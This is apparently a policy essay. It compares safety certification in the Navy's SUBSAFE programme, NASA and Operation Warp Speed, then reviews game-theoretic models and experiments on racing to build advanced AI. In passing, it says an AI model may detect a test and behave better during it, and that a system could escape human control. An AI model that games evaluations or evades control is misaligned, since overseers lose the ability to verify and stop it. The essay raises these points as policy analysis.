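On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive off New England, killing 112 naval personnel and 17 civilians. It was the first of a new class and had just spent nine months in Portsmouth Naval Shipyard. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *What Did the Thresher Disaster Court of Inquiry Find*, it could operate at 1,300 feet, nearly twice as deep as earlier post-war American submarines could.

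The Navy was building quickly to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Thresher Freedom of Information Act Request Yielding Results* argues that this competition contributed to the loss of the *Thresher*. The court of inquiry's record, which the Navy released decades later, gives that view some support. In four years the annual shipbuilding programme had grown from $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion, while the Bureau of Ships, which oversaw design and repair, had lost 700 of its 3,800 civilian posts in Washington. The court blamed no individual and attributed the faults it found to rapid technical change and "the accelerated pace of the submarine program".

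The clearest example concerns silver-brazed joints, in which a melted silver alloy seals two pipes together. Thresher had more than 3,000 large ones in systems where a leak would be dangerous. In November 1960 a five-inch joint failed on another submarine, Barbel, at a depth of about 650 feet. When Thresher arrived for its overhaul in July 1962, the shipyard agreed to inspect the submarine's old joints with a new ultrasonic test, but only on a "not-to-delay vessel" basis. In August the Bureau of Ships called such inspections urgent and told the shipyard to keep at least one test team at work throughout the overhaul.

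By 29 November the team had tested 145 old joints and rejected 20 of them (13.8%). To test more, workers would have had to strip insulation from the pipes. The shipyard's managers decided against further testing and did not tell the Bureau of Ships about the results or their decision. If the untested joints were as bad as the tested ones, more than 400 were below standard.

The Thresher papers come close to being a pre-accident record of managers rejecting a known remedy because of a deadline, which the Apollo 1 inquiries never published. The overhaul still finished almost three months late. The managers had some reason for confidence because the joints had survived about 40 dives to full depth and a series of explosive shock tests, but NASA later reasoned in much the same way about damaged O-rings.

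Nobody knows whether a joint caused the disaster. The court thought that a pipe had probably burst in the engine room, that the reactor had then shut down, and that ice had blocked the compressed air meant to bring the submarine up. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Was the Thresher Ready for Sea* disputes that a pipe burst, because people listening on a nearby ship did not hear major flooding. It argues that the submarine had become too heavy through smaller leaks and poor trim, and could not recover once it lost power. The Navy says the court could not conclusively determine the cause.

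The reactor section of the same submarine was much better protected. Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, was worried about silver-brazed joints and had all those in the reactor plant and in pipes passing through the reactor compartment replaced with welded ones. Nobody had comparable power over the safety of the rest of the submarine. The court noted that no organisation in the Navy had sole responsibility for submarine safety, and that Portsmouth was treating some building specifications as goals rather than requirements.

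### How SUBSAFE certification works

The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could go. It created SUBSAFE that June and issued the first certification criterion in December. Sullivan (2003), who was then responsible for the system's technical requirements, explained it to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. SUBSAFE is meant only to keep water out of a submarine and make sure it can surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

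Certification of a new submarine has several steps:

1. The building contract includes the SUBSAFE requirements for every part that keeps water out or helps the submarine recover.
2. Workers sign records of the materials, welds and tests. The Navy calls these records objective quality evidence.
3. A Navy office assigned to the shipyard monitors the work, and auditors inspect a sample of it.
4. The programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, assembles the evidence. The technical authority, which sets the requirements, and a separate safety office both review it.
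5. The programme manager presents the case to a senior official with representatives of both bodies in the room. Any of them can stop the process until someone resolves the problem.
6. The submarine goes to sea for trials, and a second review decides whether it can operate without restrictions.

The head of the submarine building programme signs for a new submarine, so the final signature comes from someone in the chain of command responsible for the schedule. But that official must first confirm that the technical authority and the safety office agree, so either body can block the signature, at least on paper. Sullivan gave no example of anyone using this power against a programme manager's wishes.

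SUBSAFE also establishes in advance that safety must be proved. Missing evidence is enough to prevent certification, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Before Challenger's last launch, by contrast, engineers found themselves having to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

The Navy applies similar controls to repairs. Anyone who opens a certified system has to document the work and restore the system to its certified condition. Crews and shipyards also inspect critical parts at fixed intervals. Only the technical authority can approve an exception.

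### The record before and since

Sullivan reported that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the following 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. The Navy had never lost a submarine with SUBSAFE certification, which Scorpion did not have. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause of the sinking that the programme would not have addressed.

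At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines between 1963 and 2003, but that comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect because submarines had already become safer. Only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War: Cochino in 1949, Stickleback in 1958 and Thresher. At the post-war rate, the Navy would probably have lost about seven more by 2003. The chance of losing one or none was about 1%, so luck is a poor explanation for the improvement. However, the Navy also changed its designs, training and emergency procedures after Thresher, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of certification.

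The system deteriorated after about 20 years. Reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success", and people had again begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy had started looking for such problems in 1984, without waiting for another sinking, and set up the safety office as an independent organisation in 1985. The loss of Challenger in 1986 added urgency. Staff now attend annual training, where they hear a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

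### Why the Columbia investigators chose the Navy as a model

NASA was studying SUBSAFE in the second half of 2002, shortly before it lost the shuttle Columbia, according to its *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003). The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared NASA and the Navy in detail. At NASA, the shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget, the safety requirements and any waivers, and safety staff depended on the programme for most of their funding. In the Navy, a programme manager could not change a SUBSAFE requirement without approval from both the technical authority and the body that checked compliance.

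The Board recommended that NASA set up an independent engineering authority with sole power to grant waivers, its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would also independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

NASA had tried something similar after Challenger. It created a safety office at headquarters, but the office had no direct authority over safety work in the rest of the agency. That work still depended for money on the programmes it was meant to check, which left safety staff with little power to object. Officials told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the Board found that this did not match reality.

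The Board also studied Rickover's old organisation, Naval Reactors, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its leaders encouraged dissent, and when nobody dissented, managers had to examine the decision critically themselves. The third model was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks Air Force launches. Rockets it had checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones, although differences between the rockets may explain some of the gap.

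The Board chose all three organisations for their good records, so its comparison cannot show how reliably such rules work. Its account of how NASA's arrangements failed is still persuasive, because it is based on what people at NASA did.

### How Operation Warp Speed saved time

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, with the goal of producing 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, the first of them available by January 2021. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

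Vaccine companies normally finish one stage of development before paying for the next, because most of the money would be wasted if the vaccine failed. In 2020 they ran the stages in parallel.

| Stage | Usual practice | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies, from early 2020 | Before human trials | Partly alongside human trials, or replaced by data from similar vaccines |
| Small human trials, from March 2020 | Finished before large trials | Still running when large trials began |
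| Review before large trials | About six months at one company | Three weeks at the same company |
| Large trials, from July 2020 | After the earlier stages | Overlapping with them |
| Large-scale manufacture | Mostly after the trials | During the trials, in some cases at the government's financial risk |
| Safety follow-up before a decision | At least six months for a full licence | A median of two months for emergency use |
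| First public injections | Often many years after research begins | 14 December 2020 |

Most of these changes risked money more than health. If a vaccine had failed its trial, the company would have thrown away unused doses. Every company still tested its vaccine on a small group before giving it to thousands of people. Moderna's large trial had about 30,000 participants and Pfizer's about 44,000.

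The government also supported six vaccines that used three different technologies. If each had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work was 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. The real chances were not independent, because the vaccines all targeted the same part of the virus. Having several candidates also protected the safety standard, because officials could reject one without ending the programme. NASA, by contrast, had no second spacecraft design to fall back on after the Apollo 1 fire.

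Government money explains Moderna's speed better than Pfizer's. Pfizer took no American money for development, but had a large advance order from the government.

### The two-month rule and the election

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates vaccines, wanted companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for at least two months after the last dose. KUNC's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020) reported that the agency also wanted to see at least five severe COVID-19 cases among people who had received a placebo. The two-month rule was a lower standard than the six months of safety data the FDA normally expects for a full licence, but it had a medical reason, because most side effects appear within six weeks.

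The FDA sent its draft guidance to the White House in September 2020. By then it was clear that the rule would prevent authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November, the date by which President Donald Trump had repeatedly promised a vaccine. The FDA's head, Stephen Hahn, later told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that White House officials, including the chief of staff, Mark Meadows, had objected to the two-month requirement. Local 10's *Panel details pressure campaign for unproven COVID treatment* (2022) reports the subcommittee's finding that White House concerns delayed the guidance by more than three weeks.

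On 6 October the FDA published the rule anyway, by summarising its advice to companies in an appendix to *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020), a briefing paper for its outside advisers. Hahn told the White House that the paper was coming but did not ask permission. Meadows called later that day to say the formal guidance now had approval. Roll Call reported that Trump called the rules "just another political hit job" on Twitter.

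The subcommittee had a Democratic majority and relied heavily on Hahn, who had an incentive to describe himself as firm. Two administration officials told reporters at the time that the guidance had gone through a normal review and that nobody had blocked it. But Trump's public statements leave little doubt that he opposed the rule.

The FDA's formal guidance, *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), was not legally binding, but companies had to take it seriously because the FDA could refuse to authorise their vaccines.

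The FDA had been less firm in August. Officials at the National Institutes of Health doubted the evidence for treating patients with convalescent plasma, which comes from the blood of people who have recovered. Trump accused the FDA of stalling. The FDA authorised the treatment on 23 August, the day before the Republican convention, and Hahn overstated its benefits at a press conference and then apologised. A clear rule probably helped the FDA to resist pressure over vaccines, because anyone could see whether a trial had reached two months, whereas the evidence for plasma was open to argument. Embarrassment over plasma may also have made its officials more determined.

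Waiting risked more deaths in a pandemic that had killed about 449,000 Americans by early February 2021. The FDA defended the wait mainly as a way to protect public trust. Hahn feared that weakening the rule would reduce confidence in the vaccines, and Krause and Gruber (2020) wrote in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that confidence would depend on how rigorous the criteria were. Some of the FDA's outside advisers thought two months might be too short, according to the Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccines*.

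The FDA authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December. Each was about 95% effective in its trial. By the end of January companies had released 63.7 million doses, far short of the programme's production target of 300 million, but the vaccines had met the safety requirement.

The rule never put the programme's official date for its first doses, January 2021, at risk. It conflicted with the election date, which mattered to the president but was not part of the programme's goal. Operation Warp Speed shows that a regulator can withstand political pressure, but it is weaker evidence of what would have happened if safety had put the programme's own deadline at risk.

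### Side effects found after release

By January 2021 American monitoring had detected 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. Doctors later found that both vaccines could occasionally inflame the heart muscle, mostly in young men. In April 2021 regulators paused the Janssen vaccine for ten days after six cases of a rare, dangerous form of blood clotting among about 6.8 million doses.

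Pfizer's trial had too few participants to be likely to reveal the allergic reactions. About 22,000 people received the vaccine, and at 11.1 cases per million, the chance of seeing even one case was about 22%. The trial had also excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. A longer trial would have done little to reveal the reactions, because more than 70% of them began within 15 minutes of the injection. For the clotting disorder, a trial of the same size would have had about a 2% chance of finding a case.

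The FDA could tolerate this gap because the side effects were rare, doctors reported them quickly, and officials could warn vulnerable people or pause a vaccine.

### Objections to the comparison

In both programmes, someone set a standard before the results came in, a body other than the programme's managers could refuse approval, and the government accepted financial risk or lower performance to deal with delay. Operation Warp Speed funded stages that might turn out to be useless, and the Navy let its submarines sail at shallower depths until they qualified to go deeper.

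Both programmes needed existing scientific knowledge to keep their safety thresholds. Engineers understood what seawater does to a bad pipe, and the FDA had decades of experience with vaccine trials. But Thresher shows that such knowledge was not enough. In 1962 the shipyard had a working test, alarming results and written instructions to continue, yet its managers stopped testing. SUBSAFE removed managers' authority to make that decision.

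The FDA's established reputation and legal powers also helped. A new agency without them might have given in to pressure in September 2020. The Navy created SUBSAFE within months, but inside a military hierarchy and after 129 deaths, when few people would have argued for speed.

The most serious objection is that both programmes are famous partly because they succeeded, and a country can also skip a safety threshold and succeed by luck. Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before a large trial had begun, and a later trial found that it worked well. The case for thresholds therefore cannot rest on the outcomes of these two programmes alone. It is stronger where the same organisation behaved differently under different rules, as the Navy did with the joints inside and outside the reactor compartment, and as the FDA did with plasma and vaccines.

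### Which conditions hold for advanced AI

Money is the easiest condition to meet. A government or company could train several AI systems by different methods, test them in parallel and discard those that failed. But unlike a vaccine, which has no effect in storage, a trained model can have effects before anyone outside the developer has examined it, because thieves can copy it and the developer can use it internally. A body with the power to refuse approval would therefore have to be involved well before public release, perhaps before training.

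Governments can create such a body by law. It would need its own budget and enough people who understand the technology as well as the developers do. Even the Navy struggled with staffing, and Sullivan warned in 2003 that staff cuts threatened its oversight of submarine work.

A standard for alignment is much harder to set, because researchers have no agreed test of whether an AI system has the goals its developers intended. The Navy's inspectors could reject any joint with less than 40% of its surface bonded, and inspecting a joint did not change it. An AI model, however, may detect a test and behave better during it than afterwards. Testing AI models also has the same limitation as the vaccine trials, since a model can pass 22,000 tests and still fail once in every 100,000 uses.

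Monitoring after release can make up for that only if the first failures are small and reversible. This is often true of biased advice or faulty code. It would not be true if a system escaped human control, because nobody could then be sure they could pause it.

SUBSAFE suggests a way to begin before the science is complete. Its first criterion covered only flooding and recovery, and the Navy changed it 37 times in 11 years. Regulators could likewise start with requirements for what people can already test, such as whether a model gives useful help to someone building a weapon or whether operators can reliably shut it down. These requirements would leave out much of alignment, but they would be in place before a deadline created pressure to weaken them.

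The Navy's rule about evidence would be harder to adopt. Under SUBSAFE, a builder who cannot produce the required evidence gets no certificate. If a regulator demanded equally strong proof that the most capable AI systems were aligned, no developer could now provide it. The regulator would have to block those systems or certify them on weaker evidence, and a government that believed it was in a race would have a strong reason to certify them.

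## Models and experiments on racing

Game theorists have used models to study how strongly a race encourages competitors to cut safety, and what would weaken that incentive. The models leave out most of what happened inside the historical programmes, but they allow a researcher to change one condition, such as the size of a lead, and keep everything else the same. Experiments can test whether people respond to a race as the models assume.

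### How much safety a leader can afford

Many later papers build on the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

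Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one leads by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected value of almost *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Undercutting the leader therefore pays when:

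*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > *d*/*e*

So the leader can set its safety no higher than *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 1, its safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If enmity is 0.2, the same lead allows safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%.

Mission framing could therefore raise the danger without changing the technology. If a government persuades itself that a rival's success would be a catastrophe, *e* rises, and the same lead then results in less safety.

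The model also suggests why a government might resist a strict safety threshold that would benefit everyone else. Suppose a regulator held the leader to a safety level of 0.5 when *d* is 0.1 and *e* is 1. The regulator's country would lose the race to a rival with a safety level just under 0.4, so the chance of disaster would fall from 90% to about 60%.

### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because it shrinks the leader's margin. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum *μ*, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1).

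Information can also increase the danger. The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when enmity is 1 and *μ* is 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut safety than a team that knows nothing about its position, which might win anyway and could spoil that win by cutting safety. When every team's capability is public, the leader cuts safety whenever the second team is close behind.

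There are exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. Adding teams can reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that did not need to take risks.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also found that the number of competitors matters. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do them more harm than good.

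A state could reduce the number of teams by merging its companies into one national project. But the foreign rival would still be in the race and might become more hostile in response.

### When slowing down is stable

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, whereas real developers can watch their rivals for years and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. More advanced technology earns more profit but carries a higher risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

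A firm continues development as long as this raises its profits faster than it adds risk. If another month would permanently raise profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of disaster, the firm continues, but if the chance of disaster were 4%, it would rather stop. When each firm can see immediately whether the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where the two rates are equal, because whichever stops first knows that the other will then stop too.

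That result depends on detection and trust. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing course alone. If each firm has little trust that its rival will ever stop, racing until disaster is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, better detection can make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

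In a second model, which Fudenberg and Koh set out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no risk while AI capability stays within what safety research can handle, so firms that pace themselves advance together at speed *g*. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. The outcome depends on the risk from racing:

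| Risk from racing | Which behaviour is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
| Between that and (1 − *g*)*α* | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only |

In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the risk of 0.9 falls between them. Firms that start level would each earn about 16% more if both paced than if both raced. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it raced too. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing, even though each would prefer that both slow down.

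Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less progress by waiting for it. With *g* at 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A government that funds alignment research could therefore make restraint more stable and also reduce the risk directly.

Hidden capabilities have the opposite effect. Suppose firms can see only the models their rivals have released, and each release comes a time *L* after development. A firm that secretly races during this delay gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rivals can respond. If the delay is six months and *g* is one half, the lead equals three months of development at top speed. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing is stable only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay.

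This is compatible with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the two models concern different decisions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn who is ahead and then make a single choice, so they cannot reward a rival for slowing down, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the situation of a state programme, which lasts for years, and they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

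### Where Gan's 18 and 69 months come from

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If three companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they instead follow a common rule that limits how much computing power each uses to make AI more capable, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

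The difference comes from how much risk reduction a company demands before it will accept another month's delay. Under the common rule, companies accept the delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate, *r*. For *N* racing companies, the requirement is:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the commercial winner, and *κ* measures how much a head start improves a company's chance of winning. With three companies, the first term is 0.75, because each company counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates. The second term is 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5. Racing companies therefore demand a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

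Most of the inputs are assumptions or another group's judgements:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | A worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | The same example |
| Chance of catastrophe after a year's pause | 40% | The example's figure for a different policy, which Gan applied to a pause |
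| Computing power spent on making AI more capable | 50% | Assumed |
| Winner's share of the industry's value | 50% | Assumed |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Assumed |
| Advantage of a year's head start | Odds of winning 2.5 times as high | Fitted so that companies choose to spend 50% |

The 18 months is an input, since Gan set the value of a head start to make companies race at that speed. Only the 69 months is a result, and it is extreme because companies would spend just 0.06% of their computing power on making AI more capable. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

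If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller absolute gain. The benefit of delay also depends on continued progress in safety research. Without that progress, slowing down only prolongs exposure to the danger, and neither racing companies nor a common rule would slow development.

In the model, if just one company adopts the common rule's limit, its rivals slow down only a little, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds every company. If every company must devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, they respond by racing harder, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%. Gan uses this result to argue that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, would not slow the race.

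### Why a state race could defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) challenges the case for a race between states to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance in almost every kind of thinking. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and argues that they make racing irrational.

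If superintelligence could defeat any army, including one with nuclear weapons, a rival would see a project to build it as a threat to its own existence and would have good reason to sabotage or attack the data centres before the project succeeded. If the project succeeded anyway, losing control of the system would threaten the country that built it as well as its enemies. If the developers kept control, they would hold more power at home than elections and courts could check. A race makes these last two dangers worse because it rewards speed and secrecy, leaving less time for control measures and public debate.

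Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A simple example shows the difference, using illustrative numbers for the value of each outcome to one government.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If two governments each value mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and holding back alone at 0, the better choice depends on the probability *p* that the rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is more than one half, and each government's choice depends on whether it trusts the other. If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, racing would be worth 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than 3*p*. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, and trust would not help. Whether trust can help therefore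 depends on whether racing alone is worse than mutual restraint.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also warn of war and loss of control, but they cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, a rival has less reason to attack, but a government also has less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore strongest against people who believe that the winner would dominate the world.

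### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examined when two countries would each choose to pause out of self-interest, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The answer depends on the gap in the countries' capabilities, the advantage of winning, how uncertain they are about what building superintelligence requires, and how bad they think losing control of it would be.

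A simplified calculation shows that the choice between racing and pausing can depend on how bad it would be to lose control of the technology. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1, losing the race is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If both countries pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one country races while the other pauses, it is sure to finish first but has a 15% risk of catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Pausing is better if *C* is above about 2.3. If the risk were only 5%, *C* would have to be above 9.

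Roussel and colleagues describe four situations. When both countries fear catastrophe enough, both pause. When neither fears it enough, both race, especially if they are almost level. Between these extremes, there may be a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the country behind it races to catch up.

They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. Their evidence includes polls in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. However, a moratorium would depend on what the American and Chinese governments believe, and opinion polls are only indirect evidence of that.

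### If the rival cheats or is not afraid

The best reply to these arguments is that a rival might promise to stop but continue in secret, or might believe the danger is small. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024, as *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts. The models partly support him. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that do not trust each other race until there is a disaster, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that is behind and unafraid may exploit a leader's pause.

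Katzke and Futerman answer that inspectors could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI. This is doubtful because, as Gan points out, companies use the same chips to serve customers and to train stronger models. Rendall and colleagues also note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

Even good verification may stop working after a time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, because it would have less and less left to copy. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that broke the agreement later could catch up faster. After a 24-month pause, catching up would take less than six months.

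The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more it must spend on monitoring. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which would be far too long on these numbers. The numbers are illustrative, but any agreement that leaves computing power free to grow would face the same problem.

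The reply is therefore a strong argument against a country stopping indefinitely on trust. It is a weaker argument for racing, because a rival's lack of fear does not make one's own AI safer. In Gan's example, the leader could also use part of its 12-month lead for safety work without being overtaken. And the rival may not be racing yet. Rendall and colleagues think China does not appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. If so, an American race could help create the competitor it was meant to beat.

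### An experiment with 338 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, but the players did not know when it would end.

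The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of their moves that had been unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had made six unsafe moves out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything. A player who finished behind did not face this risk and kept the points from each round.

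Over nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect about 61 points in the 10% risk group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. In the two higher-risk groups, players would have done much better if both chose safety.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people more willing to gamble would play less safely. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later.

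The scoring may help explain the first result. A player who made one unsafe move in nine rounds against a rival who always played safe would win the whole prize. That player would score about 103 points on average in the 60% group and 99 in the 90% group, so the higher maximum hardly reduced the temptation to get slightly ahead.

The researchers then looked for other patterns. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of switching to an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe. This was the most consistent result. The evidence on falling behind was weaker. After both players had made safe moves, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first moves.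 The effect of a lead was different after a player's own unsafe move.

The researchers did not plan these analyses in advance and describe the results as associations, so the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition made people less safe than they would have been alone. Unsafe players could hurt only themselves, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The most useful finding for governments is that people tended to respond to unsafe moves with unsafe moves, so if one programme takes a shortcut, another may do the same.

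### The same game with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and extended it to races with up to five players. Before interpreting the models' choices, they tested whether the models understood the game. Some recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic or relabelling the two moves could change how it played.

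The seven models did not share a strategy. Two models could make unsafe moves equally often but respond quite differently to a rival's last move or to falling behind. Adding players also had no consistent effect. The models tended towards more extreme strategies than people did. These results are a reason not to use language models as substitutes for people, or for governments, when studying an arms race. They also provide little evidence about whether the models themselves are safe, since "unsafe" was only a label for a move in the game.

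### What transfers to a state programme

The models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker, even when the competitors are countries. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), for example, models the United States and China this way. But a state programme is a hierarchy, and the people who choose its speed may not know the risk. The shipyard managers who stopped testing Thresher's joints did not tell the Bureau of Ships what they had found, and the officials who launched Challenger never heard about the engineers' objections.

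A government in that position could reason correctly from a wrong estimate of the risk. In the simplified version of Roussel and colleagues' calculation, a leader who believes that racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe will race unless a catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as victory would be good. If lower-ranking engineers know that the risk is 15%, the leader should not race if a catastrophe would be more than 2.3 times as bad. Channels for reporting hazards can therefore affect whether a country races, as well as how safely it does so.

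Secrecy makes the problem worse because it keeps outsiders from correcting a programme's estimate of its own risk and rivals from seeing whether the programme has slowed down. Hiding an AI project may therefore protect it from theft but may also leave the government unable to prove that it is showing restraint.

Organisations also respond more slowly than players in a game. In the models, a team without a rival has no reason to cut safety. The Manhattan Project, however, kept hurrying after its German rival disappeared, although the war with Japan gave it another reason to hurry.

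Voters could discourage or encourage racing. They can punish a government for an accident, which makes racing less attractive, or for losing to a foreign rival, which raises enmity. Elections also shorten politicians' time horizons. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, patience tends to favour pacing, so a leader who wants a success before the next election has more reason to race than one who expects to answer for the consequences ten years later. President Trump's attempt to get a COVID-19 vaccine before the 2020 election fits this pattern, although the regulator resisted.

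Gan's common rule works because it binds every company. A government, unlike a company, can impose such a rule by law within its own borders. But it can also reward whichever company moves fastest against a foreign rival, which increases the prize for speed.

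## What national AI strategies say about safety

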